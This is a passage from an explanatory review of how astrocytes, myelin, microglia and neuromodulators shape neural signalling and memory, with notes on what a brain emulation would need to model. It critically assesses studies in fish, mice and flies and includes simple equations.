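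Further tests pointed to adenosine as the active signal. Fish stopped sooner when the experimenters released extra ATP, but blocking the receptors for ATP itself did not prevent stopping. Blocking CD73, which makes adenosine, reduced stopping in 16 fish compared with 16 controls. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also reduced stopping.

The fish and mouse pathways differ after the adenosine step. In the fish, adenosine acts mainly through A2B receptors, and blocking A1 receptors had no effect on stopping. Adenosine excites a group of hindbrain neurons that suppress swimming, whereas in the mouse slices it makes excitatory terminals release less transmitter. Both pathways reduce activity, but a modeler who copied the last step from mice to fish would get the mechanism wrong. The model would need a map of which cells carry which receptors.

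### Fly astrocytes that need a first signal

In *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*, Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) examined what makes astrocytes respond. They dissected out the nervous systems of fly larvae, blocked spikes with a toxin, and added one chemical at a time. The astrocytes responded to octopamine and tyramine, the fly's counterparts of noradrenaline, but not to dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine or GABA. About three minutes after a dose of tyramine, they responded to all four.

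The 2024 preprint *Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* explains how this works for dopamine. Astrocytes continually pull dopamine receptors in from their surface. Tyramine lowers cyclic AMP, which slows this removal and leaves more receptors where dopamine can reach them. Lowering cyclic AMP with a drug had the same result for dopamine but not for glutamate or acetylcholine, so responses to those two must depend on some other change. Raising calcium by a different route did not make astrocytes responsive to any of the transmitters tested.

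This change can reverse dopamine's effect on a circuit. Dopamine normally reduced the activity of the larva's dopamine neurons, but it strongly increased their activity after treatment with a drug that keeps receptors on the cell surface. The reversal disappeared when the team removed one type of dopamine receptor from the astrocytes. Larvae whose astrocytes had little of this receptor crawled normally but took longer to turn over when rolled onto their backs.

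Noradrenaline similarly made cultured rat astrocytes respond to a dose of dopamine that had been just too weak before. This effect came from alpha-2 receptors, however, while the mouse hippocampus results depend on alpha-1. Guttenplan and colleagues also leave open whether mammalian astrocytes switch on, as fly astrocytes seem to, or only become more sensitive.

The rule may not hold for all fly astrocytes. *Gliotransmission of D-serine promotes thirst-directed behaviors in Drosophila* reports recordings from living flies in which glutamate alone raised calcium in some astrocytes, lowered it in others and left the rest unchanged. Those flies may have already released octopamine during handling, or astrocytes in different places may follow different rules.

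### Other synapses, other modulators and human brains

None of the three papers includes experiments on human brain tissue, and the mouse results come from one set of excitatory synapses. The slices also contained a drug that blocks the main inhibitory receptors, so the experiments can't show what noradrenaline does to inhibition.

Whether astrocytes strengthen or weaken synapses can depend on the circuit, even when the modulator and the released molecule are the same. In the spinal cord, *Hes5+ astrocytes potentiate primary afferent Aδ and C fiber-mediated excitatory synaptic transmission* found that stimulating astrocytes strengthens certain excitatory synapses in a pain pathway. Chen and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gordon and colleagues in which noradrenaline triggered ATP release from glia and synapses became stronger.

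For *Norepinephrine links astrocytic activity to regulation of cortical state* (2023), Reitman, Tse and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of live mice, where neurons fire less in step during arousal. They concluded that astrocytes help the neurons return to synchrony afterwards, based partly on mice whose astrocytes lacked the alpha-1 receptor subtype that Lefton and colleagues studied. This fits the idea of a delayed brake on arousal, but it doesn't show that adenosine is the brake in that region.

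Astrocytes also respond to dopamine, acetylcholine and oxytocin. In the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, dopamine makes them release ATP. Lefton and colleagues suggest re-examining all three modulators. Nobody has yet repeated the full comparison of neuronal and astrocytic receptors for each one, so it would be premature to route them all through astrocytes in a model.

### The dispute over gliotransmission

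Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether astrocytes signal to neurons in a healthy brain. In 1989, Steve Finkbeiner, a graduate student in Stephen Smith's laboratory at Yale, added glutamate to a dish of astrocytes and saw waves of calcium pass from cell to cell. The team proposed in 1990 that astrocytes might form a long-range signalling system. *Novel astrocyte targets* recounts that astrocytes in brain slices also responded to glutamate, GABA, noradrenaline and acetylcholine. From 1994, laboratories reported gliotransmission, in which glial cells release molecules that act on neurons.

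A series of negative results followed. Some researchers gave astrocytes a foreign receptor so that a drug could raise their calcium without affecting neurons. Others bred mice without IP3R2, the main channel through which IP3 releases calcium in astrocytes. According to *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes*, neither change noticeably altered excitatory transmission in slices of mouse hippocampus, and mice without the channel showed few behavioural deficits. If astrocytes depended on calcium to send important signals to neurons, one would expect these mice to have obvious problems.

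Supporters of gliotransmission replied that deleting IP3R2 removes the large calcium rises in the cell body but spares much of the activity in the fine processes, which are nearest the synapses. The method of stimulation may matter too, since releasing calcium directly inside astrocytes triggered glutamate release in experiments where activating astrocyte receptors did not. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* offers another explanation, that astrocytes may need inflammatory molecules as well as calcium to release transmitters. Gliotransmission would then occur mostly in damaged or diseased tissue.

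The two sides set out their cases together in 2018. Fiacco and McCarthy (2018), in *Multiple Lines of Evidence Indicate That Gliotransmission Does Not Occur*, accepted that experimenters can force astrocytes to release transmitters but denied that astrocytes do so in healthy brains. They noted that calcium waves don't spread between astrocytes in healthy tissue and that astrocytes seemed to lack the machinery neurons use to release transmitter from vesicles, the small packets that hold it. Savtchouk and Volterra (2018), in *Gliotransmission*, cited positive results from many laboratories and argued against a yes-or-no verdict. An earlier review, *What do we know about gliotransmitter release from astrocytes?*, had also described release through membrane channels, which would not need vesicles.

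Some of the contradictions may arise because only some astrocytes release glutamate. *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS* (de Ceglia, Ledonne and colleagues, 2023), from Volterra's group, combined eight sets of gene-activity data from the mouse hippocampus and sorted its astrocytes into nine groups. Only one group expressed the full set of genes for releasing glutamate from vesicles. The team then stimulated 24 astrocytes while imaging glutamate. Nine released it reliably, in under a second and at particular spots. When the team deleted a protein that loads glutamate into vesicles, only 3 of 24 responded.

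Calcium rose in every astrocyte the team tested, so a calcium rise alone doesn't show which cells release glutamate. A laboratory that sampled only a few astrocytes could easily have missed the ones that do, especially outside the region this team chose because it expected to find many there. The finding weakens the argument that astrocytes lack the machinery to release glutamate. But most of the stimulation was artificial, so the imaging is weaker evidence of how often these cells release glutamate under natural conditions.

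The 2025 papers shifted the argument from glutamate to ATP and adenosine. Neither the mouse nor the fish paper establishes how ATP leaves the cell, so both are compatible with release through channels. The fish results are harder for sceptics to dismiss than most earlier work, because the fish's own noradrenaline started the process during natural behaviour. But they don't explain why mice without IP3R2 do so well. If noradrenaline weakens synapses through IP3 and calcium, those mice should lack much of the effect. Lefton and colleagues did not test those mice, though they suppressed astrocyte calcium in three other ways.

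In Quanta Magazine's 2026 account, Douglas Fields, who was not involved in the work, says the experiments put astrocytes' role in neuromodulation beyond doubt. Fields has long studied astrocytes, and the article quotes none of the sceptics. As of 2026, one path from noradrenaline through astrocytes to neurons seems to have strong support, while the everyday importance of glutamate release from astrocytes remains open. An emulation would also need rules specific to the noradrenaline path. In The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior*, Guttenplan says that astrocyte calcium has no clear relationship to its effects. Calcium was associated with more neuronal activity in his experiments and with less in earlier ones.

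### The pathway on the ladder of evidence

The zebrafish work covers the first three rungs of the previous section's ladder with its measurements, activation experiments and blocking experiments. Because the fish released their own noradrenaline, the blocking experiments removed a signal of natural size and timing.

The extra calcium pump also comes close to a clamping test, although it lowers calcium rather than holding it at a chosen value. It reduced the surge but left small local calcium signals in place, so the fish mainly lost the variation in calcium. This is good evidence for a computational role, since simple metabolic support should have worked just as well at a steady calcium level.

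In mice, iβARK had a similar effect on one kind of synapse. Spontaneous calcium signals and ordinary transmission stayed normal, but most of noradrenaline's effect disappeared. These experiments used brain slices, so they support a role for astrocytes in setting synaptic strength but don't show whether that role matters for thought. In flies, the evidence from blocking experiments extends to behaviour, but the team added tyramine and dopamine from outside when it measured the astrocytes' responses, so the strength of their natural responses is less certain.

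### Variables a model would need

A minimal version of the mouse pathway adds three changing quantities to a spiking network: noradrenaline N, astrocyte calcium C and adenosine A. One simple way to connect them is:

$$\tau_C \frac{dC}{dt} = -C + f(N) \qquad \tau_A \frac{dA}{dt} = -A + kC \qquad w_{ji}(t) = w_{ji}^{0}\,[1 - r(A)]$$

Here f gives the calcium response to noradrenaline, k sets how much adenosine the calcium produces, and r is the fraction by which adenosine weakens a synapse. The time constants τ_C and τ_A would be seconds or longer, compared with 20 ms for the neuron's membrane. N also needs an equation, with the firing of the locus coeruleus as its input.

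A modest change in synaptic strength can have a large effect on firing. The integrate-and-fire neuron from the first section fires about 38 times a second when steady input holds g at 10 mV. Reducing every weight by 27%, as in the mouse slices, lowers g to 7.3 mV, so the neuron takes 63.8 ms to reach threshold and fires about 15 times a second. A 30% reduction would stop it from firing. This example applies a mouse measurement to a fly neuron model and uses an input close to threshold, so it shows only that such changes can matter.

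Scaling the weights also fails to capture how adenosine changes a synapse's response to closely spaced spikes. Adenosine lowers the release probability, which makes the response to the second of two such spikes stronger relative to the first. Lefton and colleagues measured this shift. A faithful model would therefore change the release probability and let each synapse's response depend on its recent activity.

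The functions are harder to supply than the equations. Lefton and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether an astrocyte's output grows steadily with calcium or appears only above a threshold. Models of single astrocytes exist, including one in *Dopamine facilitates the response to glutamatergic inputs in astrocyte cell models*, but fitting one to a particular brain would require measurements that a connectome doesn't contain.

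The computation needed to emulate astrocytes depends on how finely they signal. A mouse astrocyte covers about 100,000 synapses, so a few slow variables per cell would add almost no computation. If each fine process acts separately, the number of variables could approach the number of synapses. Covelo and Araque (2018) reported that single astrocytes release different transmitters depending on the neuronal activity they detect, so an emulation would need more than one output per cell to reproduce this.

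A modeller might not need to represent the astrocyte. If calcium and adenosine follow noradrenaline with a delay, a slow filter on the noradrenaline level could replace it. In the fish, the filter's output would have to build up over repeated failed swims, but the filter could still be a single equation. The fly results are harder to reduce to a filter. Two larvae with the same dopamine level can respond differently if only one encountered tyramine three minutes earlier, so the model would also have to track how many dopamine receptors remain on the astrocytes' surface.

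## Glia in learning and memory

The adenosine signal that weakens synapses in the mouse hippocampus fades within minutes, so it can't hold a memory for a month. Most neuroscientists think long-term memories depend on lasting changes in a small set of neurons called an engram. These neurons become active when an animal learns something and again when it recalls it. *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (Brzostowicki, 2026) describes two experiments behind this view. In 2009, Sheena Josselyn's group destroyed the neurons that fear learning had recruited in mice, and the memory disappeared. Destroying a similar number of random neurons had no effect. In 2012, Steve Ramirez and colleagues reactivated neurons linked to a fear memory, and the mice froze in a place where they had never received a shock.

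Several laboratories have since tried similar tests on astrocyte ensembles, sets of astrocytes marked by an experience. If these ensembles store part of a memory, a scan of neurons and synapses would miss that part. If they only control whether a memory held in synapses lasts or can be recalled, an emulation might need just a few slowly changing variables to model them.

### Reactivating astrocytes marked by fear

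The two main studies used contextual fear conditioning, in which a mouse receives mild foot shocks in a chamber and later freezes there if it remembers them. Both also relied on Fos, a gene that cells switch on for a few hours after certain kinds of stimulation.

Williamson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-associated astrocyte ensembles regulate memory recall*, worked mainly in the hippocampus. They bred mice whose astrocytes make a DNA-cutting enzyme after receiving the drug tamoxifen. A virus then supplied a gene for a second enzyme, which a cell could make only if it had the first enzyme and had switched on the gene Fos. *Recent optical approaches for anatomical and functional dissection of neuron–astrocyte circuitry* explains that the second enzyme turned the cell permanently red. The red astrocytes had larger and longer calcium signals than before and interacted preferentially with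 engram neurons.

According to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes star in memory storage, recall*, 2 to 3% of hippocampal astrocytes contained the Fos protein 90 minutes after the shocks. Over the whole experiment, 10 to 20% of the astrocytes in two parts of the hippocampus became labelled. The second figure is probably higher because the label is permanent, so cells that switch on Fos at different times all count.

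The team used a drug and an engineered receptor to reactivate the labelled astrocytes while the mice were in a neutral chamber. The mice froze, and the engram neurons became more active. Activating astrocytes that had no link to the fear memory did not change the animals' behaviour, so the freezing was not a general effect of stimulating astrocytes.

In the blocking experiment, the team deleted the gene for NFIA, a protein that regulates other genes, from the labelled astrocytes. Texas Children's reported that the mice could no longer recall the fear memory but could recall others. The mice still froze when the team activated the engram neurons directly. A separate experiment deleted Fos itself from astrocytes and weakened recall, but this result is harder to interpret. Yongjie Yang, who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that the deletion came before learning and might have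 impaired the astrocytes more generally.

Activating astrocytes without selecting them by experience has had mixed effects in other studies. In *Temporal cortex astrocytic Gi-GPCR signaling regulates learned threat responses*, a 2026 study of mice, activating either of two receptor pathways in temporal cortex astrocytes did not significantly change how long the mice froze at a learned cue. *Astrocytes as Active Participants in Memory* (Meron Asher and Goshen, 2025) reports that stimulating hippocampal astrocytes with light during the hour after training weakened the memory through adenosine. These experiments differ from Williamson and colleagues' in region, timing and method, but they make it less likely that activating astrocytes brings back a memory regardless of which ones are activated.

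### A trace that prepares astrocytes for recall

Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025), in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, mapped ensembles across about 80% of the mouse brain. They also made astrocytes change colour permanently if Fos was active within about six hours of an injection. This let them label cells after the shocks in one group of mice and after recall a day later in another. One control group received no shocks, and another received shocks but stayed in the home cage on the day of labelling.

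Neurons switched on Fos after both the shocks and recall. Astrocytes hardly responded to the shocks, but many responded to recall, especially in the amygdala, a region important for fear. Mice that stayed in their cages showed no such rise, so the rise was not just a delayed reaction to the shocks.

This seems to contradict Williamson and colleagues, who found ensembles after learning. *Beyond neurons* (Bakr and Salama, 2026) attributes the difference to novelty. Dewa and colleagues had let their mice explore the chamber for 15 minutes a day on three days before the shocks, while Williamson and colleagues had not. When Dewa and colleagues skipped this step, many astrocytes switched on Fos during conditioning, including in the hippocampus. The explanation is convincing, but it means that the hippocampal ensemble might partly mark a new place rather than its association with a shock.

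The measured size of the ensemble also depends on the method. When Dewa and colleagues sequenced RNA from single cells in the amygdala, 2.9 to 4.2% of astrocytes were Fos-positive, and Fos levels were about twice as high after recall as after the shocks. The permanent label showed a difference of more than thirtyfold, which the team attributes to the label adding up activity over several hours. An all-or-nothing label can also exaggerate a modest difference if most cells fall just below the level that triggers it.

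In the proposed mechanism, amygdala astrocytes gradually make more noradrenaline receptors after the shocks. This primes them to switch on Fos at recall, when noradrenaline arrives while engram neurons are active. Activity of the beta-1 receptor gene roughly doubled for up to three days and returned to its starting level by day 14. Stimulating noradrenaline neurons or amygdala neurons alone labelled few astrocytes, but stimulating both labelled many. Silencing either group during recall made the astrocyte ensemble smaller.

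Cyclic AMP matters more here than in the hippocampal pathway from the previous section, where calcium was the main internal signal. In cultured astrocytes, noradrenaline induced Fos mainly through cyclic AMP, and a rise in calcium alone did not induce it. A model that tracked only astrocyte calcium would miss much of this mechanism.

Dewa and colleagues tested the ensemble's effect on memory in three ways:

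- They blocked IGFBP2, a protein that the recall-activated astrocytes release, by infusing an antibody into the amygdala after each of several daily recall sessions. The mice froze less in later sessions, while a control antibody had no effect.
- They put a stronger version of iβARK, the signal-suppressing protein from the mouse experiments in the previous section, into the astrocytes that recall had marked. These 11 mice froze less at the second recall than at the first. Another 13 mice, given an inactive version, kept freezing.
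- They gave amygdala astrocytes extra beta-1 receptors, which made the recall ensemble about three times larger. After a single weak shock, these mice froze more at the second recall. After three shocks, they also froze more in a different chamber, so a larger ensemble made the memory less precise.

The iβARK result could mean that the memory weakened after the first recall, or that the mice needed those astrocytes during the second. Jun Nagai, who led the work, told Brzostowicki that iβARK stays in the cells permanently, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The antibody experiment is better evidence for stabilisation because the team infused the antibody just after recall, when memories are thought to become temporarily unstable. But the antibody blocks IGFBP2 from any source, so the experiment can't show that the IGFBP2 came from the ensemble.

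### Do astrocytes store the content of a memory?

A third ensemble, in the nucleus accumbens, suggests that astrocytes matter for more than fear. Marta Navarrete's group trained mice to associate a flash of light with sugar water from dispensers on two sides of a chamber. Reactivating the astrocytes marked during learning strengthened each mouse's preference for one dispenser. Silencing them made the mice divide their visits more evenly. Navarrete told Brzostowicki that astrocytes are necessary and sufficient for memory.

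*The emerging role of astrocytes in spatial cognition, action and Alzheimer's disease* (Gaborit, Arabi and Mariotti, 2026) makes a similar claim about the ensembles in all three regions. The claim is too strong for the amygdala, because Dewa and colleagues did not make mice recall a memory by reactivating the ensemble, and Nagai himself thinks it is too early to call astrocytes part of the engram.

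An astrocyte ensemble could trigger recall without containing the memory. Astrocytes near engram synapses might only excite the neurons that hold the memory's content. This would also explain why deleting NFIA from one ensemble spares other memories. Josselyn suggested to The Transmitter that the astrocytes may act as a pointer to the engram.

The best evidence for this view comes from Williamson and colleagues, who found that activating engram neurons in mice restored the fear response even when the astrocytes lacked NFIA. However, they activated these neurons with a drug, whereas normally the sight and smell of the chamber must activate them. The result therefore shows that activating the engram could still cause freezing, but it leaves open whether the synapses alone hold everything needed for these cues to activate the engram.

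Dewa and colleagues conclude that astrocytes probably don't encode the experience itself, because disturbing the ensemble left the first recall unchanged. This argument, which Bakr and Salama repeat, is weaker because iβARK appeared only in astrocytes marked during the first recall, so it couldn't have affected that recall. Extra beta-1 receptors were already present during that recall and didn't change it, but adding receptors doesn't test whether the mice needed the astrocytes.

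A better reason to doubt that this trace stores the content of a memory is that beta-1 receptor activity returns to normal within two weeks, while a fear memory can last much longer. Dewa and colleagues compare the ensemble to an eligibility trace, a comparison that fits their results well. In learning theory, an eligibility trace is a temporary mark that makes a synapse or cell ready to change if a second signal arrives.

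The best way to distinguish storage from control would be to mark the astrocytes and neurons active during one learning event, then activate those astrocytes while silencing those neurons. If the mice still showed the learned response, and only to the right cue, the astrocytes would have to store some of the memory's content or reach it without those neurons. Dheeraj Roy, a neuroscientist at the University at Buffalo, told Brzostowicki that existing viruses and engineered receptors make this experiment possible in principle. Nagai thinks it needs tools with better control over timing.

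A negative result would be hard to interpret. Ciaran Murphy-Royal, another astrocyte researcher, points out that engram neurons drive the freezing, so silencing them could prevent the response wherever the memory was stored. His group also found that when they reduced receptors for adrenaline-like signals on amygdala astrocytes, mice walked to the edge of a raised platform and looked over. A mouse might therefore freeze less because it is less afraid, even if its memory is intact.

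So far, the evidence better supports a role for glia in controlling memory than in storing it. It also partly explains why mice without the calcium channel IP3R2 seemed to behave almost normally, a puzzle in the gliotransmission dispute. According to Meron Asher and Goshen, these mice have trouble with older memories, including fear and spatial memories. Tests soon after learning would miss this problem.

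### Mice with human astrocytes

In *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning in adult mice*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) asked whether human glia would change how a mouse learns. They took human foetal glial progenitor cells, which can develop into several kinds of glia, and injected them into newborn mice whose immune systems were too weak to reject them. Many of the progenitors spread through the forebrain and became astrocytes.

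The new astrocytes kept human features. They were larger than mouse astrocytes, contacted more synapses and transmitted calcium signals faster, according to *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models*. They also connected to the mice's own astrocytes. In brain slices, synapses strengthened more after repeated stimulation. The mice did better in a maze and in fear conditioning, according to *Astrocyte alterations in neurodegenerative pathologies and their modeling*, and were better at noticing when an object had moved.

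Han and colleagues gave other mice glial progenitors from mice, which improved neither synaptic strengthening nor learning. Surgery or extra glia alone therefore can't explain the effect of the human cells. But this control doesn't show that the human astrocytes' larger size or faster calcium signals were responsible, because human cells differ from mouse cells in many other ways. The team's tests suggested that part of the effect came from TNF-alpha, an immune signal that can increase the number of glutamate receptors at a synapse. In that case, the human glia might have made synapses easier to strengthen without processing any information themselves. An emulation could represent this as a higher learning rate.

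Human glia had varied effects in later transplants into mice. In *Human glia can both induce and rescue aspects of disease phenotype*, glia carrying the Huntington's disease mutation impaired movement in healthy mice. Healthy human glia partly relieved the disease in mice that had it, and brought potassium levels between cells closer to normal. A 2022 study, *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, used glia with a mutation that causes inherited Alzheimer's disease. The mutation was associated with better spatial learning, particularly in males, and with greater activity of genes for myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. Most of the transplanted cells remained progenitors of myelin-making cells, so astrocytes are an unlikely explanation. The team urges caution in interpreting such a complex model.

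The 2013 experiment is on the second rung of the ladder of evidence because it added something and behaviour changed. It shows that a difference in glia can alter learning, but can't show how much a mouse's own glia normally contribute.

### A model that stores memories in astrocytes

*Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which astrocytes store content. An associative memory is a network that recovers a whole stored pattern from part of it, as a person might recall a song from its first notes. In the classic version, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, the weights between pairs of neurons store the patterns.

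The new model has N neurons and a single astrocyte. Each pair of neurons i and j has a synapse, and a fine branch of the astrocyte, called a process, wraps around it. Three quantities change over time: the neuron's voltage x_i, the state of the synapse s_ij, and the calcium in the process p_ij. With outside inputs left out, they follow

$$\tau_n \dot{x}_i = -\lambda x_i + \sum_j g_{ij}\,\phi_j$$

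$$\tau_s \dot{s}_{ij} = -\alpha s_{ij} + \phi_i\phi_j + \psi_{ij}$$

$$\tau_p \dot{p}_{ij} = -\gamma p_{ij} + \sum_{k,l} T_{ijkl}\,\psi_{kl} + g_{ij}$$

Here φ_i is a neuron's firing rate, g_ij is the strength of a synapse and ψ_ij is the output of an astrocyte process. Each depends on the corresponding x, s or p. λ, α and γ set how fast each quantity leaks away. T_ijkl sets how strongly calcium in the process at synapse kl affects the process at synapse ij, and these coefficients hold the memories. In the model, calcium levels change during recall while the coefficients stay fixed, so a snapshot of calcium would not capture the memories. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* (Yamamoto and Takano, 2025), however, describes the model as storing information in calcium states.

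Kozachkov and colleagues define an energy for the whole system. It has one term each for neurons, synapses and processes, and three more for their interactions:

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\phi_i\phi_j \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\psi_{ij}g_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i,j,k,l}T_{ijkl}\,\psi_{ij}\psi_{kl}$$

If the coefficients have certain symmetries, the energy never rises as the system runs. The network therefore settles into a low point, like a ball rolling into a valley, and each memory is one such valley. To find the valleys, the team solved for the settled synapses and processes and substituted the results into the equation for the neurons. The remaining interaction energy involves four neurons at a time:

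$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i,j,k,l}T_{ijkl}\,\phi_i\phi_j\phi_k\phi_l$$

An ordinary synapse links two neurons. The astrocyte lets two distant synapses affect each other, and so links four.

These four-way links increase capacity because they separate the correct memory more sharply from the others. Suppose each memory is a random pattern of +1s and −1s across N neurons, and the network is in one of the stored patterns. That pattern overlaps with itself by N, while every other pattern overlaps with it by about √N, with a random sign. Each memory pushes the neurons in proportion to its overlap in a classic network, but in proportion to the cube of its overlap in the astrocyte model. The table gives rough values for 100 neurons.

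| | Classic network | Neuron-astrocyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Push from the correct memory | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Typical push from each other memory | 10 | 1,000 |
| Stored memories at which interference matches the correct push | about 100 | about 1,000,000 |
| Coefficients that hold the memories | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

The interference grows only with the square root of the number of memories because many of the random pushes cancel. Usable capacity is well below these limits, but it grows roughly as N in the classic network and N³ in the astrocyte model. The astrocyte model has about N² neurons, synapses and processes in total, so the number of memories it stores per component grows in proportion to N. Krotov and Hopfield's earlier biological design used additional neurons to produce similar many-way interactions, but its number of memories per component stayed constant as the network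 grew.

The astrocyte's advantage looks less impressive if one counts coefficients instead of parts. Both networks in the table store roughly one bit per coefficient at their limits, and the one with the astrocyte stores more because it has far more coefficients to adjust. According to Kozachkov and colleagues, a network in which each process connects to r others can store about rN memories. If r stays constant as N grows, capacity grows no faster than in the classic network. Storing the full N³ memories requires every process to connect directly to every other.

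Real astrocytes may not meet that requirement. Yamamoto and Takano describe fine branches that handle clusters of roughly ten or more synapses, far from connecting everything. The storage rule also requires separately adjustable coefficients, many of which are negative when the patterns consist of +1s and −1s. Ordinary diffusion can't supply a negative coefficient, because more calcium in one place never directly lowers the calcium next to it. The cell would need a more complicated transport process that learning could adjust.

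The simulations don't test the large capacity. In one, the network stored 25 small images and retrieved the four that the team showed. In another, the team dropped the symmetry requirements and trained the network to fill in images with about 40% of their pixels hidden. This shows that recall doesn't require exact symmetry, but the team trained the network with a standard machine-learning algorithm and didn't claim that astrocytes learn this way.

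The model shows that astrocytes could store memories, but provides no evidence that they do. Kozachkov and colleagues propose testing this by blocking the movement of calcium inside astrocytes, which should impair recall if the model is correct. But it should also impair recall if astrocytes only help neurons retrieve what synapses store, so this test alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

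If the model were correct, emulation would be much harder. An astrocyte that contacts a million synapses has a trillion ordered pairs of processes, and a connectome records none of the coefficients between them. No result from the ensemble experiments so far requires storage on this scale.

### New myelin and old memories

Oligodendrocytes are the glia that make myelin, which makes spikes travel faster along a fibre. At 0.5 metres per second, spikes take 10 ms to travel along a 5 mm fibre. If new myelin raises their speed to 2 metres per second, they take 2.5 ms. In the first section's example, a 10 ms difference in timing between two groups of signals determined whether a neuron fired.

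Pan, Mayoral and colleagues (2020), in *Preservation of a remote fear memory requires new myelin formation*, tested whether new myelin matters for memory. Fear conditioning made mice produce new oligodendrocytes, the cells that make myelin, in the medial prefrontal cortex. In other mice, the team deleted a gene that precursor cells need to become oligodendrocytes. These mice remembered the shocks normally the next day but poorly a month later. Over that month, prefrontal neurons changed their response to the conditioning chamber in normal mice but not in the altered mice. Clemastine, a drug that promotes myelin formation, improved the month-old memory but also made mice more fearful in other places.

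This experiment comes close to a clamping test. The mice kept their existing myelin, so their fibres still worked, and the deletion mainly prevented new myelin from forming. Nearly constant myelin was enough for memory after a day but not after a month. The main weakness is that oligodendrocytes also supply fibres with fuel and take up potassium. The experiment therefore supports a role for new myelin in remote memory, but it doesn't prove that new myelin works by changing conduction delays.

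### Microglia and forgetting

Microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, can engulf and digest synapses. They identify some of these synapses by complement, a set of proteins that also marks bacteria for removal. *Microglia mediate forgetting via complement-dependent synaptic elimination* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this process causes forgetting in healthy adult mice.

Mice normally freeze less as weeks pass after fear conditioning. When researchers removed most of the microglia, or stopped them from engulfing material, the mice forgot less, and more of the original engram neurons became active at recall. Removing microglia has many side effects, so more convincing evidence comes from an experiment that made the engram cells produce CD55, a protein that blocks complement. This also reduced forgetting. General changes in immune activity are unlikely to explain the result,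 because only the cells that held the memory were protected.

### Slow rules for delays and wiring

The fly model in the first section gives every connection the same 1.8 ms delay and keeps its wiring fixed. An emulation could include myelin by giving each connection its own delay, d_ji, that changes with activity:

$$\tau_d \frac{d\,d_{ji}}{dt} = d^{*}(a_j) - d_{ji}$$

Here a_j is the recent activity of the sending neuron, d* is the delay that this level of activity would eventually produce, and τ_d is days or weeks. A more accurate rule might also depend on whether signals from different neurons arrive together.

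For microglia, the model could remove synapses at random, with a probability that depends on their activity and complement marking. Over a time Δt, the probability of losing a synapse would be

$$1 - e^{-\lambda_{ji}\Delta t}$$

where λ_ji is the removal rate. At a rate of 0.01 per day, chosen only as an example, a synapse would have a 26% chance of disappearing within 30 days. Silent or marked synapses would have higher rates, and the model would also need a rule for forming new ones.

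A similar rule could model the astrocyte ensemble that Dewa and colleagues described. Each amygdala astrocyte would have a readiness value that rises over the day after a frightening event and falls over the next two weeks. If recall brought noradrenaline and engram activity together while readiness was high, the model would make the strengths of the active synapses last longer. This assumes that the astrocytes control memories without storing them.

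A program could update these rules once per simulated hour, so measurement is again the harder part. Electron microscope images show where myelin and synapses are, which gives the model a starting point, but not how fast delays change or how many noradrenaline receptors an astrocyte has. Detecting complement proteins would also require molecular labels.

The mouse experiments suggest that, over months of simulated time, an emulation with fixed myelin, and therefore fixed signal delays, might lose old memories that a living brain would keep. Fixed wiring might cause the opposite error, because an emulation that never removed synapses could retain memories that a living brain would forget.

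## How neuromodulators reconfigure a circuit

Neuromodulators can change what a circuit does within seconds without altering its wiring diagram, whereas changes in myelin and wiring take days or weeks.

### From release to a changed neuron

Acetylcholine, dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin come mostly from small groups of neurons deep in the brain, whose fibres branch through much of it. Each fibre has many varicosities, small swellings that store and release the modulator. Some varicosities form ordinary synapses, while others release the modulator into the fluid between cells, where it can reach any neuron with a suitable receptor. This is called volume transmission. Many other neurons, including most in the cortex, can also signal this way by releasing neuropeptides from dense-core vesicles.

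The process runs as follows:

1. Spikes reach a varicosity and make it release the modulator.
2. The molecules diffuse outwards while enzymes break them down or transporters pull them back into cells.
3. Some bind to receptors. A few kinds of receptor are themselves ion channels and act within milliseconds. Most start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell, which takes longer to build up and fade.
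4. Those reactions alter ion channels, the probability that a terminal releases transmitter, or the rules by which synapses strengthen and weaken.

Acetylcholine can do several of these things at once. *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* (Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) summarises recordings from slices of cortex. One family of acetylcholine receptors excites neurons directly. Another closes potassium channels that normally limit a neuron's firing, and also makes both excitatory and inhibitory terminals release less transmitter. Dopamine's best-known effect on plasticity is to determine whether recently active synapses change at all, as in the rule that Minnick and colleagues added to the fly model.

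A neuromodulator's effect depends as much on the receiving cell as on the modulator itself. Dopamine usually makes deep cortical neurons more excitable through D1 receptors, but it can make them less excitable through D2 receptors. A modeller therefore needs a receptor map here too, and the map for noradrenaline has to include astrocytes.

### How far and how fast modulators travel

Older accounts often describe neuromodulators as a bath that covers a whole region evenly. A simple equation shows when that picture fails. If M is the concentration of a modulator, D is how fast it diffuses, k is the rate at which the tissue removes it and S is its release, then

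$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial t} = D\nabla^2 M - kM + S$$

Dopamine's diffusion coefficient in brain tissue, D, is very roughly 250 square micrometres (µm²) per second. A molecule takes about r²/6D to wander a distance r, or 3 ms for 2 µm, 17 ms for 5 µm and nearly 7 seconds for 100 µm, but it is usually removed before it gets that far. The typical distance it covers before removal is √(D/k), where k is the removal rate. If dopamine lasts about 50 ms, a plausible figure for the striatum (a region important for movement and reward), this distance is only 3.5 µm. Neuropeptides have no comparable transporters, so they can last longer and travel further.

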